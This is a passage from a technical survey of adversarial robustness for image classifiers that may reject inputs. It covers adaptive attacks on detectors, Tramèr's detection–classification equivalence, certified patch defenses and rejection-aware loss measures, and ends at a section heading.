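Pang and colleagues argue that a system should reject inputs it would mislabel, not inputs that someone has altered. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary network, because it mislabels almost every altered picture. In their test, its accuracy under a short PGD attack was 0.2%, but an adversarially trained network still labelled 53.6% of the altered pictures correctly. A perfect detector of attacks would reject all of the altered pictures, while a perfect detector of mistakes would reject only the 46.4% that the network mislabelled.

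Detecting mistakes is difficult in practice. When Pang and colleagues rejected the pictures on which the adversarially trained network was least confident, accuracy on accepted inputs rose only from 53.6% to 57.2%. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of the right answers, it rejected only about 18% of the wrong ones.

A threshold on the probability the network gives to the true label would have raised accuracy to 88.8%, but computing that probability requires knowing the true label. Pang and colleagues therefore train a second output to estimate it. Under a longer PGD attack, their method reached 58.2%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary confidence. Their argument about what to reject is convincing, but on this evidence their method gains less than one percentage point.

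The rule of Yin and colleagues suits the forbidden upload discussed earlier, while Pang and colleagues' principle suits the defaced road sign. Robust error with detection doesn't distinguish the two designs, because it never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error, whatever the picture's underlying label. An evaluator who cares about the difference should also report the share of altered pictures that the system rejected but the classifier would have labelled correctly.

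### Attacking both parts at once

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector. One detector, which reads the classifier's internal activations, had caught 99% of simpler attacks, but it caught only 81% of the strong attack's pictures and rejected 28% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They then attacked the classifier and each detector together, and evaded all ten detectors.

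Their usual method was to combine the classifier and detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", which it outputs whenever the detector flags the picture. An ordinary targeted attack on this network then finds pictures that get the chosen wrong label without a flag. Evading the detector that reads internal activations raised the average L2 distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still invisible.

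The same method mostly failed at first against a detector that runs the network many times with randomly disabled neurons and rejects pictures whose outputs vary too much. The detector caught 60% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner then optimized the average loss over several fixed random choices of disabled neurons and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times the usual distortion, although the changes remained imperceptible. An evaluator who stopped at the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the detector, even with the right definition of success.

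Carlini and Wagner mostly scored detectors by the average distortion needed to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. This avoids choosing a distortion budget, but the result still depends on the detector's threshold. For a detector that measures how typical a picture's internal representation is of its class, they required altered pictures to score as more typical than half the training pictures. Pang and colleagues used a similar median rule in one test of their own system. Fooling the classifier alone took an L2 distortion of 0.87, while also evading the detector took 3.28. A detector that rejects only 5% of clean pictures is much easier to evade than one that rejects half of them, so these distortions overstate the protection at ordinary thresholds.

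### Perturbation waste

A common way to attack the classifier and detector together is to add the detector's score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the classifier's loss. Bryniarski and colleagues show that this can fail because, depending on the weight, the attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the label stays right, or produce a very confident wrong label that the detector easily flags. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited budget on a condition that the picture already meets. A weight that works early in the search may also stop working later.

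Their selective attack checks the label at every step. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the attack takes a step to fool the classifier. Otherwise it takes a step to lower the detector's score.

But a step against one part can undo progress against the other, so their orthogonal attack first removes the conflicting component. Suppose, in two dimensions, the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0) and the best direction for evading the detector is (−0.6, 0.8). A step of (1, 0) moves 0.6 backwards along the evasion direction. Subtracting that component leaves (0.64, 0.48), which makes 64% of the original step's progress against the classifier and, to a first approximation, doesn't change the detector's score.

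Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors with targeted attacks, each of which had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the better result of their two attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.01, except for the steganalysis detector, on which they ran only the orthogonal attack.

| Detector | Success reported earlier | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
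|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot (planted weaknesses that lure attacks) | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis (internal activations) | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency (disagreement with a second network) | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis (relations between neighbouring pixels) | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, all four detectors offer little protection. Every attack succeeded at that rate with the larger budget of 0.031, so the abstract's claim of 0% accuracy with 0% detection is true there. It is not true for every detector at the budget of 0.01.

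A false positive rate of 50% is far too high for practical use, but testing at that rate shows how altered pictures score compared with clean ones. The honeypot detector accepted at least 93% of the altered pictures while rejecting half of the clean ones, so it scored the altered pictures as more normal. The steganalysis result is close to what we would expect if altered and clean pictures had the same scores. It is also weaker evidence about the published defense, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the defense's original classifier with a small neural network whose gradients they could follow, and tested only the simpler of its two sets of features.

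### When the definition was right but the attack was weak

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested three detection defenses whose inventors had already tried attacks designed to evade the detector. The first defense compares the classifier's outputs on a picture with and without added noise. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures to match the output scores of a clean picture from another class, averaging over the noise. Every altered picture fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged none of them, a lower rate than for clean pictures.

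Another defense rejects a picture if noise changes its label too easily, which catches altered pictures near a decision boundary. It also rejects a picture if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label, which catches those far from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial picture that the classifier mislabeled with very high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defense detected none of the altered pictures.

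The defense of Yin and colleagues has one detector for each class. If the classifier returns "dog", the dog detector decides whether to accept the picture. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. It could therefore produce a picture that the classifier labeled "dog" but that the truck detector accepted, even though the system would check only the dog detector.

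Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time and attacked the classifier and that class's detector together. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a variant that classifies with the detectors alone, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

In these cases, a different definition of success wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the inventors had already tried to fool both the classifier and the detector. They needed an attack that was better at fooling both at once. Many of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined had a more basic problem, because their inventors had tested them only against attacks that ignored the detector.

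Some newer methods train the detector against attacks on it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeatedly alters pictures to evade a detector, then adjusts the detector's parameters to catch them. But the search finds the worst picture only approximately, and Yin and colleagues had also trained their detectors on adversarial examples. A detector trained this way still needs to be tested with a new attack on the complete system, scored at a stated false positive rate.

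### Certified alarms against patches

Some defenses come with a proven guarantee, so they don't depend on the strength of an attack. An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a sticker, where the attacker can change the pixels freely. Certain patch defenses guarantee that the system will either give the right label or raise an alarm wherever the attacker puts a patch up to a given size, though the label may be wrong when the alarm is raised.

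A simple version covers part of the picture with a blank mask, records the classifier's label, and repeats this with the mask in many positions. The positions must be close enough together that every possible patch is completely hidden by the mask in at least one of them. The system accepts the picture only if all the labels agree, and otherwise raises an alarm.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every mask. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks will hide it completely, leaving the same image as the clean picture under that mask, so the classifier will still label it correctly. The system raises an alarm if any of the labels differ, so if there is no alarm, they must all be right. An evaluator can calculate the certified score without running an attack, by counting the clean test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every mask.

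The attacker can still cause an alarm by changing the label under a single mask. If patches produced the results in the 100-image example, the certificate could cover at most 60 images, and the attacker could still prevent the system from labelling 35 of them.

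## Does permission to reject make robustness easier?

Allowing a classifier to reject inputs at most doubles the budget at which it can achieve a given robust error, provided that computing time is unlimited. Robust error with detection never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error. A detector given an altered picture of a cat therefore only has to reject it, which seems easier than working out what the picture originally showed, while an ordinary classifier still has to answer "cat". Tramèr proved in 2022 that any detector with a given robust error at a budget of ε can be converted into a classifier that never rejects and has no higher robust error at ε/2. The conversion also works in reverse, from a classifier at ε/2 to a detector at ε.

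### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier receives a picture x̂, which someone may have altered, and does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.
3. If no such picture exists, guess a label at random.

Suppose the detector handles the original picture x, with true label y, acceptably at budget ε. Then it labels x as y, and it either rejects or labels as y every other picture within ε of x. An attacker now moves x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted picture x′. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route),

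distance from x to x′ ≤ distance from x to x̂ + distance from x̂ to x′ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of x, and its label must be y too. The search always finds an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The new classifier is therefore right at ε/2 on every picture that the detector handles acceptably at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, since it copies the detector's answer whenever the detector gives one.

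The search succeeds only because the definition of robust error with detection requires the detector to accept the clean picture. If the detector rejected everything, a classifier built from it would guess every time.

A picture with a single grey value shows why the budget halves. Suppose the clean picture is a cat with value 100, and ε is 8 steps. The detector labels values from 97 to 103 "cat", rejects 92 to 96 and 104 to 108, and labels 109 and above "dog". The classifier searches up to 4 steps either side of the value it receives. If the attacker moves the value to 104, the classifier searches from 100 to 108 and finds only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 106, the classifier searches from 102 to 110 and finds both labels.

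Tramèr notes that limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier for a task can get below a certain robust error at ε, no detector can get below that error at 2ε. (His text gives ε/2 for the detector, apparently by mistake, since the theorem doubles the budget.) The argument works only for limits that hold no matter how much computation the classifier uses. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, but an efficient detector could still exist.

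### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers who send data over noisy lines have long known a similar relation. Suppose a code sends 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two of the three digits, the result is neither codeword, so the receiver detects the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearer codeword. If 000 was sent, this works after one flip, because 010 is nearer to 000, but fails after two, because 110 is nearer to 111.

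A code that detects a given number of errors can also correct half as many, because detection requires its codewords to be far enough apart. In Tramèr's argument, a clean picture is a codeword, the alteration is noise, and searching for a nearby picture the classifier accepts is decoding.

### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

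Suppose the attacker moves x by up to ε to a picture x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ with label ŷ. Then the robust classifier gives the label ŷ to every picture within ε/2 of x̂. It also gives the correct label y to every picture within ε/2 of x. The picture halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so ŷ equals y. The detector therefore never accepts a wrong label for a picture within ε of x.

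This direction lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean picture only if the classifier gives the same label to every picture within ε/2, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench, a public ranking. Taking those figures as exact, the construction would turn this classifier into a detector with 75.28% accuracy both on clean pictures and under attack at 16/255. The detector would reject about 18% of all clean pictures even though the classifier had labelled them correctly. For a service that is rarely attacked, this loss would matter far more than the larger budget.

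### The 90% comparison, then and now

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defense A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defense B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022 the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have been suspicious of claim A. Claim B deserves the same suspicion because it implies claim A if computing time is ignored. Many researchers would still have found claim B easier to believe, since they thought detection was the easier task.

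Classifiers have improved since then. The top classifier in Bunzel's comparison must score between 75.28% and 93.6% at 4/255, because robust accuracy can't increase with the budget. The earlier classifier scored 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, which suggests about 66% at 8/255, or 13 points less than at 4/255. If the same gap applied to the newer classifier, it would score about 88% at 4/255, and the invented 90% would be an advance of about 2 points instead of 11. This is a rough guess, and the two baselines aren't quite alike, because RobustBench also ranks classifiers trained on extra data.

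### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr then made the same comparison for 14 published detectors. He chose them partly because their papers gave enough information, usually a false positive rate and a miss rate, to bound the robust error with detection. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier more robust than the best one he had for comparison. The five CIFAR-10 examples below come from Ma and Liu (2019), Lee and colleagues (2018), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), Miller and colleagues (2019), and Yin and colleagues, whose class-by-class detectors were mentioned earlier.

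| Detector | Budget with rejection | Claimed robust accuracy | Implied budget without rejection | Best classifier at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 13/255 | 44% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
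| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 0.85 | 66% |

The three L∞ claims would still be extraordinary today. No CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's L∞ comparison exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, so none can reach 80% at 10/255 or 13/255. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is higher than the best clean accuracy among the 98 classifiers, about 95.2%.

Other claims exceeded the baseline by much less. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier, and the claim for one ImageNet detector was 7%, compared with 5%. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits the five in the table but not all 12. His ImageNet baselines also came from 2019 and were fairly weak. His comparison classifier scored 30% at 5/255, whereas the 30 ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's comparison average about 47%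 at 4/255.

Tramèr thinks the inventors made implausible claims mainly because most of them had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. He treats their results as estimates of the worst case, but an inventor who claimed only to catch certain known attacks would not have implied anything about robust classification.

Later attacks confirmed many of the suspicions. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded three of these detectors, those of Grosse and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues defeated the defense of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma and greatly weakened that of Yin and colleagues.

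They also broke a detector that passes this test, the noise-comparison defense of Roth and colleagues described earlier. Its claims amounted to at least 66% at 8/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255. The test can therefore show that a claim is suspicious, but a claim that passes may still be false.

### Certified defenses

Tramèr also compared two defenses on CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021). The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which implies that a computationally inefficient detector exists with 39% at 8/255. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues runs efficiently and reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector reached 32% at 16/255.

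The close match supports the idea that rejection doubles the budget, although the comparison uses only two pairs of numbers. Tramèr also warns that his reduction means less for certified defenses. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every picture within the budget, so an inefficient classifier with a much better certificate would not be surprising.

At a fixed budget of 8/255, the classifier has a certified accuracy of 33% and the detector 37%, so rejection gains four points. The gain could be larger for uncertified defenses. By the reverse construction, the older classifier's 79% accuracy at 4/255 becomes 79% at 8/255 with rejection, compared with about 66% without it. Tramèr concludes that permission to reject helps little, if at all, but where accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows, a factor of two in the budget can change accuracy by many points,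 at least in theory.

### An impossible search and other assumptions

Nobody can run these constructions. If each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values may move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² candidate pictures to check, a number with 2,932 digits. A search using gradient steps is possible, but it may miss an accepted picture that exists. So a good detector might exist in practice even if no usable classifier of the same quality does.

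A limited search could still be useful for testing. Suppose an evaluator starts from a rejected picture at distance ε/2 from the original, moves it by up to another ε/2 until the detector accepts it, and finds that the label is wrong. The final picture is within ε of the original, so it is a successful attack on the detector.

The argument also needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that the size of an adversarial patch does not. If the attacker puts a small patch in one corner, the search might add another in the opposite corner. The result would differ from the original by two patches, so a guarantee against one patch wouldn't cover it. The patch certificates described earlier therefore can't be converted in this way.

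Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but the reverse proof also needs a point halfway between two pictures. The L∞ and L2 norms provide one (the average of the two pictures), but some metrics don't, such as the number of flipped digits in the three-digit code. A majority vote corrects any single flip, so it is robust at a distance of 1.5. Doubling that distance would require a detector robust to three flips, but no such detector exists, because three flips turn 000 into 111, which is also a valid codeword.

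Randomness also complicates the conversion. Tramèr proves the theorems for deterministic systems and says they extend easily to randomized ones. The simplest extension uses one random draw for the whole search, so its guarantee depends on the detector's error against an attacker who sees that draw.

The equivalence also assumes that rejecting an altered picture carries no penalty, so two defenses that are equivalent in Tramèr's sense can differ greatly in practice. A detector could reject every altered road sign and score 90% at 8/255, leaving the driver without an answer. The classifier built from it would classify 90% of the signs correctly, but only for alterations up to 4/255. Jiefeng Chen and colleagues later generalized the result to rejections that carry a penalty.

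### Is data or computing power the limit?

Tramèr answers the objection about computing time by arguing that extra computation isn't known to make classifiers more robust. His constructions use the trained detector or classifier as it is and need no further training data. If a shortage of data is what limits robustness, a detector that could be turned into a much more robust classifier would be a breakthrough, even if that classifier were too slow to use.

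Tramèr gives two pieces of evidence that a lack of data limits robustness. First, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that, for an artificial task of separating two bell-shaped clouds of points, a robust classifier needs more data than an ordinary one, no matter how much computation it uses. Second, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, so the difficulty is in achieving robustness on new pictures. Tramèr adds that his classifier uses unlimited computation only when it classifies an input. Unlimited computation during training would presumably help more.

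Later work makes the distinction between data and computation less clear. According to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), training on pictures from a diffusion model produced the first classifier with over 90% clean accuracy and over 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 without external datasets. The extra pictures helped, as Tramèr's argument would predict, but they came from computation rather than new photographs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robustness grew with the size of both the network and the generated dataset until it levelled off near 90%, partly because some altered pictures also fooled people.

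All of this extra computation went into training, so it doesn't contradict Tramèr's narrower point about computing more per answer. Diffusion purification does use a lot of computation per answer, but the better attacks described earlier reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 42% at 8/255, far below the 75% of the top adversarially trained classifier. Tramèr's reply therefore still looks reasonable for image classifiers, though it is based on experience and one artificial task.

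### Mitigation and detection under computational limits

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that extra computation at answering time helps in at least one setting. An earlier version by Gluch and Goldwasser alone, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, separates two kinds of defense under limits on computation, which might seem to conflict with Tramèr's equivalence.

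In that version, a defender trains a model and publishes it, and an attacker studies the model and sends a batch of inputs. The attacker has no perturbation budget and may send any inputs. Defense by detection must flag the batch if the published model gets too many of the inputs wrong. Defense by mitigation can either flag the batch or compute better answers after seeing the inputs. Neither defense may flag natural batches often.

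For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender who has a detector can mitigate attacks by returning the published model's answers along with the detector's flag. Defenders can also build a detector from a mitigating defense, without an intractable search, by comparing the defense's answers with the published model's. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 1%. On a natural batch of 1,000 pictures, the model and the defense will each usually make at most 20 errors, so they will disagree on at most 40 pictures. The detector flags the batch if they disagree on more than 40. If an unflagged attack causes more than 70 errors in the published model, the mitigating defense must be wrong on more than 30 of the same pictures, which rarely happens if that defense is successful.

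The comparison fails for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Two good translations of a sentence may share almost no words, so disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind for which mitigation is possible but detection isn't, assuming that certain cryptographic tools are secure.

Each question has a difficulty level k, backed by a cryptographic proof that k different digital signatures exist. A valid answer must prove that at least k + √k signatures exist, with the square root rounded down. Suppose the published model can answer questions up to level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps submitting the model's answer as the next question until they reach level 10,100, where a valid answer needs 10,200 signatures and the model has only about 10,100. The attacker then encrypts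 this question, and because half of all natural questions are also encrypted, a detector can't tell it from an ordinary one. The defender can still answer it by collecting about 100 more signatures from fresh examples.

The later version proves a similar separation for running time. There, a defense also succeeds if it flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones, even a lower one. The honeypot detector described earlier would pass this test at its 50% setting, because it flagged at most 7% of the altered pictures. An attacker could restore the usual rate by adding pictures that the detector flags.

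None of this conflicts with Tramèr's theorems. He compares systems that may reject with systems that must always answer, and he limits the size of the alteration but not the computation. Gluch and colleagues instead limit computation or data, and both of their defenses may raise a flag. Their separation also concerns only generative tasks, and it favours mitigation because the defender can answer questions correctly without being able to recognize them as attacks.

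## When abstaining has a cost

A self-driving car that can't read a road sign may have to hand control to the driver, who may not be ready at high speed. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to limit how often a classifier abstains. Someone who makes the car abstain by putting a sticker on the sign has caused harm, even if the car never misreads the sign. An upload filter, by contrast, can usually refuse a forbidden picture without harming anyone.

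But even a filter can be harmed when an attacker forces it to reject pictures. If every refusal goes to a human moderator, an attacker can overwhelm the moderators with work, and if an attacker can alter other people's pictures, refusing those pictures punishes their owners instead of the attacker. Robust error with detection, which never counts rejecting an altered picture as an error, suits only a filter without these problems. Other systems need a score that penalizes rejection.

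### A fixed price for every rejection

The simplest scheme gives every rejection the same cost c, with a cost of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the classifier's best label has a probability q of being wrong, answering has an average cost of q, so the classifier should reject when q is greater than c. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied rejection in 1957 and 1970. The X-ray classifier described earlier, which rejects any picture it is less than 90% sure of, follows the rule with c = 0.1.

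Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, apply this price to attacked inputs with two classes. They assume that c lies between 0 and 1/2. At 1/2 or above, rejecting never pays, because the likelier of two labels is wrong at most half the time. At 0, the classifier can reject everything for free. Their adversarial loss is

average over test inputs (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of cost(x′) ]

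where cost(x′) is 1 for an accepted wrong label, c for a rejection and 0 for the right label. The attacker therefore causes a wrong label if possible and otherwise settles for a rejection.

In the 100-image example used for detectors, the attacker can cause a wrong label on 30 images, only a rejection on 35, and neither on 25. The other ten are already rejected or wrong when clean, so each adds between c and 1 to the total loss. With c = 0.2, the 30 wrong labels and 35 rejections add 30 + 7 = 37, and the other ten images add between 2 and 10, so the average loss is between 39% and 47%.

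Kato and colleagues make training practical by replacing this loss with an upper bound that adds the worst case for wrong labels to the worst case for rejections. The bound can include a penalty for both on the same picture, although no single altered version of it is both mislabelled and rejected.

### A price that falls with the size of the alteration

A constant rejection loss penalizes every rejection equally. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that rejecting a barely altered picture is worse than rejecting a heavily altered one, because the system could probably have classified the barely altered one correctly. They use a loss ℓ(r) that depends on the distance r between the clean and the altered picture and never increases with r. A step loss is 1 up to a distance of α₀ε and 0 beyond it. A ramp loss, (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, starts at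 1 and falls to 0 at the edge of the budget, r = ε, in a straight line if t = 1 and faster at first if t is larger.

The total robust loss is the same worst-case average as before, except that a rejection now incurs a loss of ℓ(‖x′ − x‖). Among the alterations an attacker can use to cause a rejection, the smallest incurs the highest loss.

The motivating example is a network trained on MNIST with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), a method that trains a network to give low confidence on altered images so that a confidence threshold can reject them. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the network had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected some alteration of size 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget, and the standard score did not reflect this at all.

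This sensitivity matters even without an attacker. Addepalli and colleagues added random noise of size 1/255 to CIFAR-10 pictures, and a CCAT network rejected 78.6% of them. An ordinary network correctly classified 92.4% of pictures with the same kind of noise. A little dirt on a camera lens could have a similar effect.

A penalty for abstaining that falls as the change to the image grows is an odd measure of harm, because the driver loses the same information whether the sticker on the sign is large or small. The penalty measures how avoidable the rejection was, which is useful for comparing designs, but someone calculating the damage from an attack may prefer a constant penalty. Chen and colleagues also note that the penalty could depend on the image. Failing to read a stop sign, for example, is worse than failing to read a parking sign.

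### The robustness curve

An evaluator often doesn't know what price the eventual user will put on a rejection. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve, from which users can calculate the loss at their own price. For each α between 0 and 1, a test picture counts as an error if either of these is true:

- some altered picture within αε of it gets a wrong label or a rejection
- some altered picture within ε of it gets an accepted wrong label

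At α = 0, only rejections of clean pictures count as errors, which gives robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts, which gives ordinary robust error. The error curve never falls as α increases, and it is flat for a classifier that never rejects. The robustness curve is one minus the error curve.

The total robust loss is the height of the error curve at α₀ if the penalty for abstaining is a step function, and the area under the curve if the penalty is linear. Steeper ramps give a weighted average of the curve, with more weight on small α.

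In the 100-image example, the error curve starts at 40% (30 wrong labels under attack and ten failures on clean images) and ends at 75%, once the 35 forced rejections count too. Suppose the smallest alterations that trigger those 35 rejections are spread evenly between 0 and ε. The curve then rises in a straight line, 40% + 35% × α, and different prices give these losses:

| Price of rejecting an altered image | Total robust loss |
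|---|---|
| Free | 40% |
| Full price up to 0.1ε, then free | 43.5% |
| Ramp with t = 4 | 47% |
| Ramp with t = 2 | 51.7% |
| Linear (t = 1) | 57.5% |
| Always full price | 75% |

We can check the linear result without the curve, because the 35 rejected images add half a point each on average, which brings the loss from 40% to 57.5%. If a tiny alteration were enough to cause each of the 35 rejections, as with the CCAT network, the linear loss would be close to 75%. If each needed nearly the whole budget, the loss would be close to 40%. Robust accuracy with detection would be 60% in every case.

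### How much rejection can help

Chen and colleagues also prove how far rejection can help when some rejections count as errors. Take any two-class classifier that never rejects, and build a new system that rejects every picture within δε of the classifier's decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. The new system's error at α is at most the original classifier's robust error at the budget

ε′ = the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

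Each term comes from one way the system can fail. Suppose the attacker forces a rejection by moving a picture at most αε. The moved picture is then within δε of the boundary, so the original was within (α + δ)ε of it. Now suppose the attacker gets an accepted wrong label by moving the picture up to ε. The moved picture must be on the wrong side of the boundary and more than δε from it, or the system would have rejected it. Moving it back by δε towards the original keeps it on the wrong side, at most (1 − δ)ε from the original.

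A wider rejection zone therefore prevents more wrong labels but makes rejections easier to force. The best width for a given α is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0, ε′ is ε/2, as in Tramèr's equivalence. At α = 0.5 it is 0.75ε, and at α = 1 it is ε, so rejection no longer helps. But a system has only one δ, which can't be the best width for every α. With δ = 1/4, the best width for α = 0.5, the bound at α = 1 is the original classifier's error at 1.25ε, which may be worse than not rejecting.

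The paper calls this bound tight, but its example shows only that the two sides can be equal. The classifier in that example mislabels one of the points without an attack, so the two sides would also be equal at a much smaller budget.

A simpler example does show that the budget can't be smaller. Suppose each picture has a single grey value, the cat's is 100, the dog's is 112, ε is 8 steps and α is 0.5. The system must label 104 "cat" because it is within 4 steps of the cat, but must not do so because it is also within 8 steps of the dog. Every system therefore fails on at least one of the two animals. A classifier that never rejects and switches labels at 106 gets both right at any budget below 6 steps (three-quarters of ε).

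Whether a rejection zone is worthwhile depends on how far the pictures are from the boundary. Suppose half of them are 0.9ε away and half are 1.1ε away. Without rejection, the attacker succeeds on the closer half, so the loss is 50%. With δ = 1/4, the attacker can't get any wrong label accepted, but can force rejections by moving the pictures 0.65ε and 0.85ε. If the loss from a rejection falls linearly with this distance, these rejections count as 0.35 and 0.15, and the average loss is 25%. If every rejection counts as a fixed loss c, the average loss is c, so the rejection zone helps only if c is below 0.5.

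### A defense that checks nearby pictures

Chen and colleagues built consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), a defense based on this principle. For each input picture, CPR uses a few steps of PGD to look for a nearby picture with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps within a radius of about 1.4/255, chosen so that the system rejects about 5% of the clean pictures it would have labelled correctly. The search adds computation to each answer, and it can miss a nearby change of label, which attackers can exploit.

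Testing a curve takes an inner attack, which looks for a rejected picture within αε, and an outer attack, which looks for a picture within ε that the classifier accepts and mislabels. Chen and colleagues ran several of each on 1,000 test pictures and counted a picture as an error if any attack on it succeeded. The following table gives the total robust loss for two penalties for abstaining. The budget ε is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

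| System | MNIST, free | MNIST, ramp t = 2 | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, ramp t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, rejecting on low confidence | 6.0% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 94.5% | 72.3% | 98.4% |
| TRADES with CPR | 4.2% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

CPR is the best of the three on CIFAR-10 under either penalty. On MNIST, it is best if rejection isn't penalized but does worse than ordinary confidence thresholds under the ramp. Chen and colleagues explain that small alterations of digits are easy to classify, while CPR tends to reject large ones, which this ramp still penalizes. The weakness is much clearer in the full curve, where robust accuracy on MNIST with TRADES and CPR fell from 95.8% at α = 0 to 0.4% at α = 1, so an attacker who wanted rejections could get one for almost every digit. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 57% to 46% or lower.

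CPR also did better than the other methods at budgets larger than those used in training. According to the abstract, it cut the loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This is a relative reduction, as the loss at 16/255 fell from 84.9% to 78.7%, or about 6 percentage points.

The step penalties in these experiments are less informative for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues set α₀ to 0.05 and 0.1, which at 8/255 means alterations of 0.4/255 and 0.8/255. An ordinary image file stores colour values in multiples of 1/255, so it can't hold changes that small. CPR's losses at both settings were the same as with no penalty for rejection, but the smallest change an attacker could make in an ordinary file is 1/255, or α = 0.125. CCAT's loss was already 100% at the smaller setting.

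A minimum acceptance rate can replace a penalty for abstaining. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes training a classifier to make as few errors as possible on the attacked pictures it accepts, while requiring it to accept a set share of them. The paper warns that training for robust accuracy alone can make a classifier's uncertainty a worse guide to its mistakes. The required rate also limits how many rejections an attacker can force, but at a rate of 80%, an attacker can still force the classifier to reject one in five attacked pictures.

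### Attacks that aim for rejection

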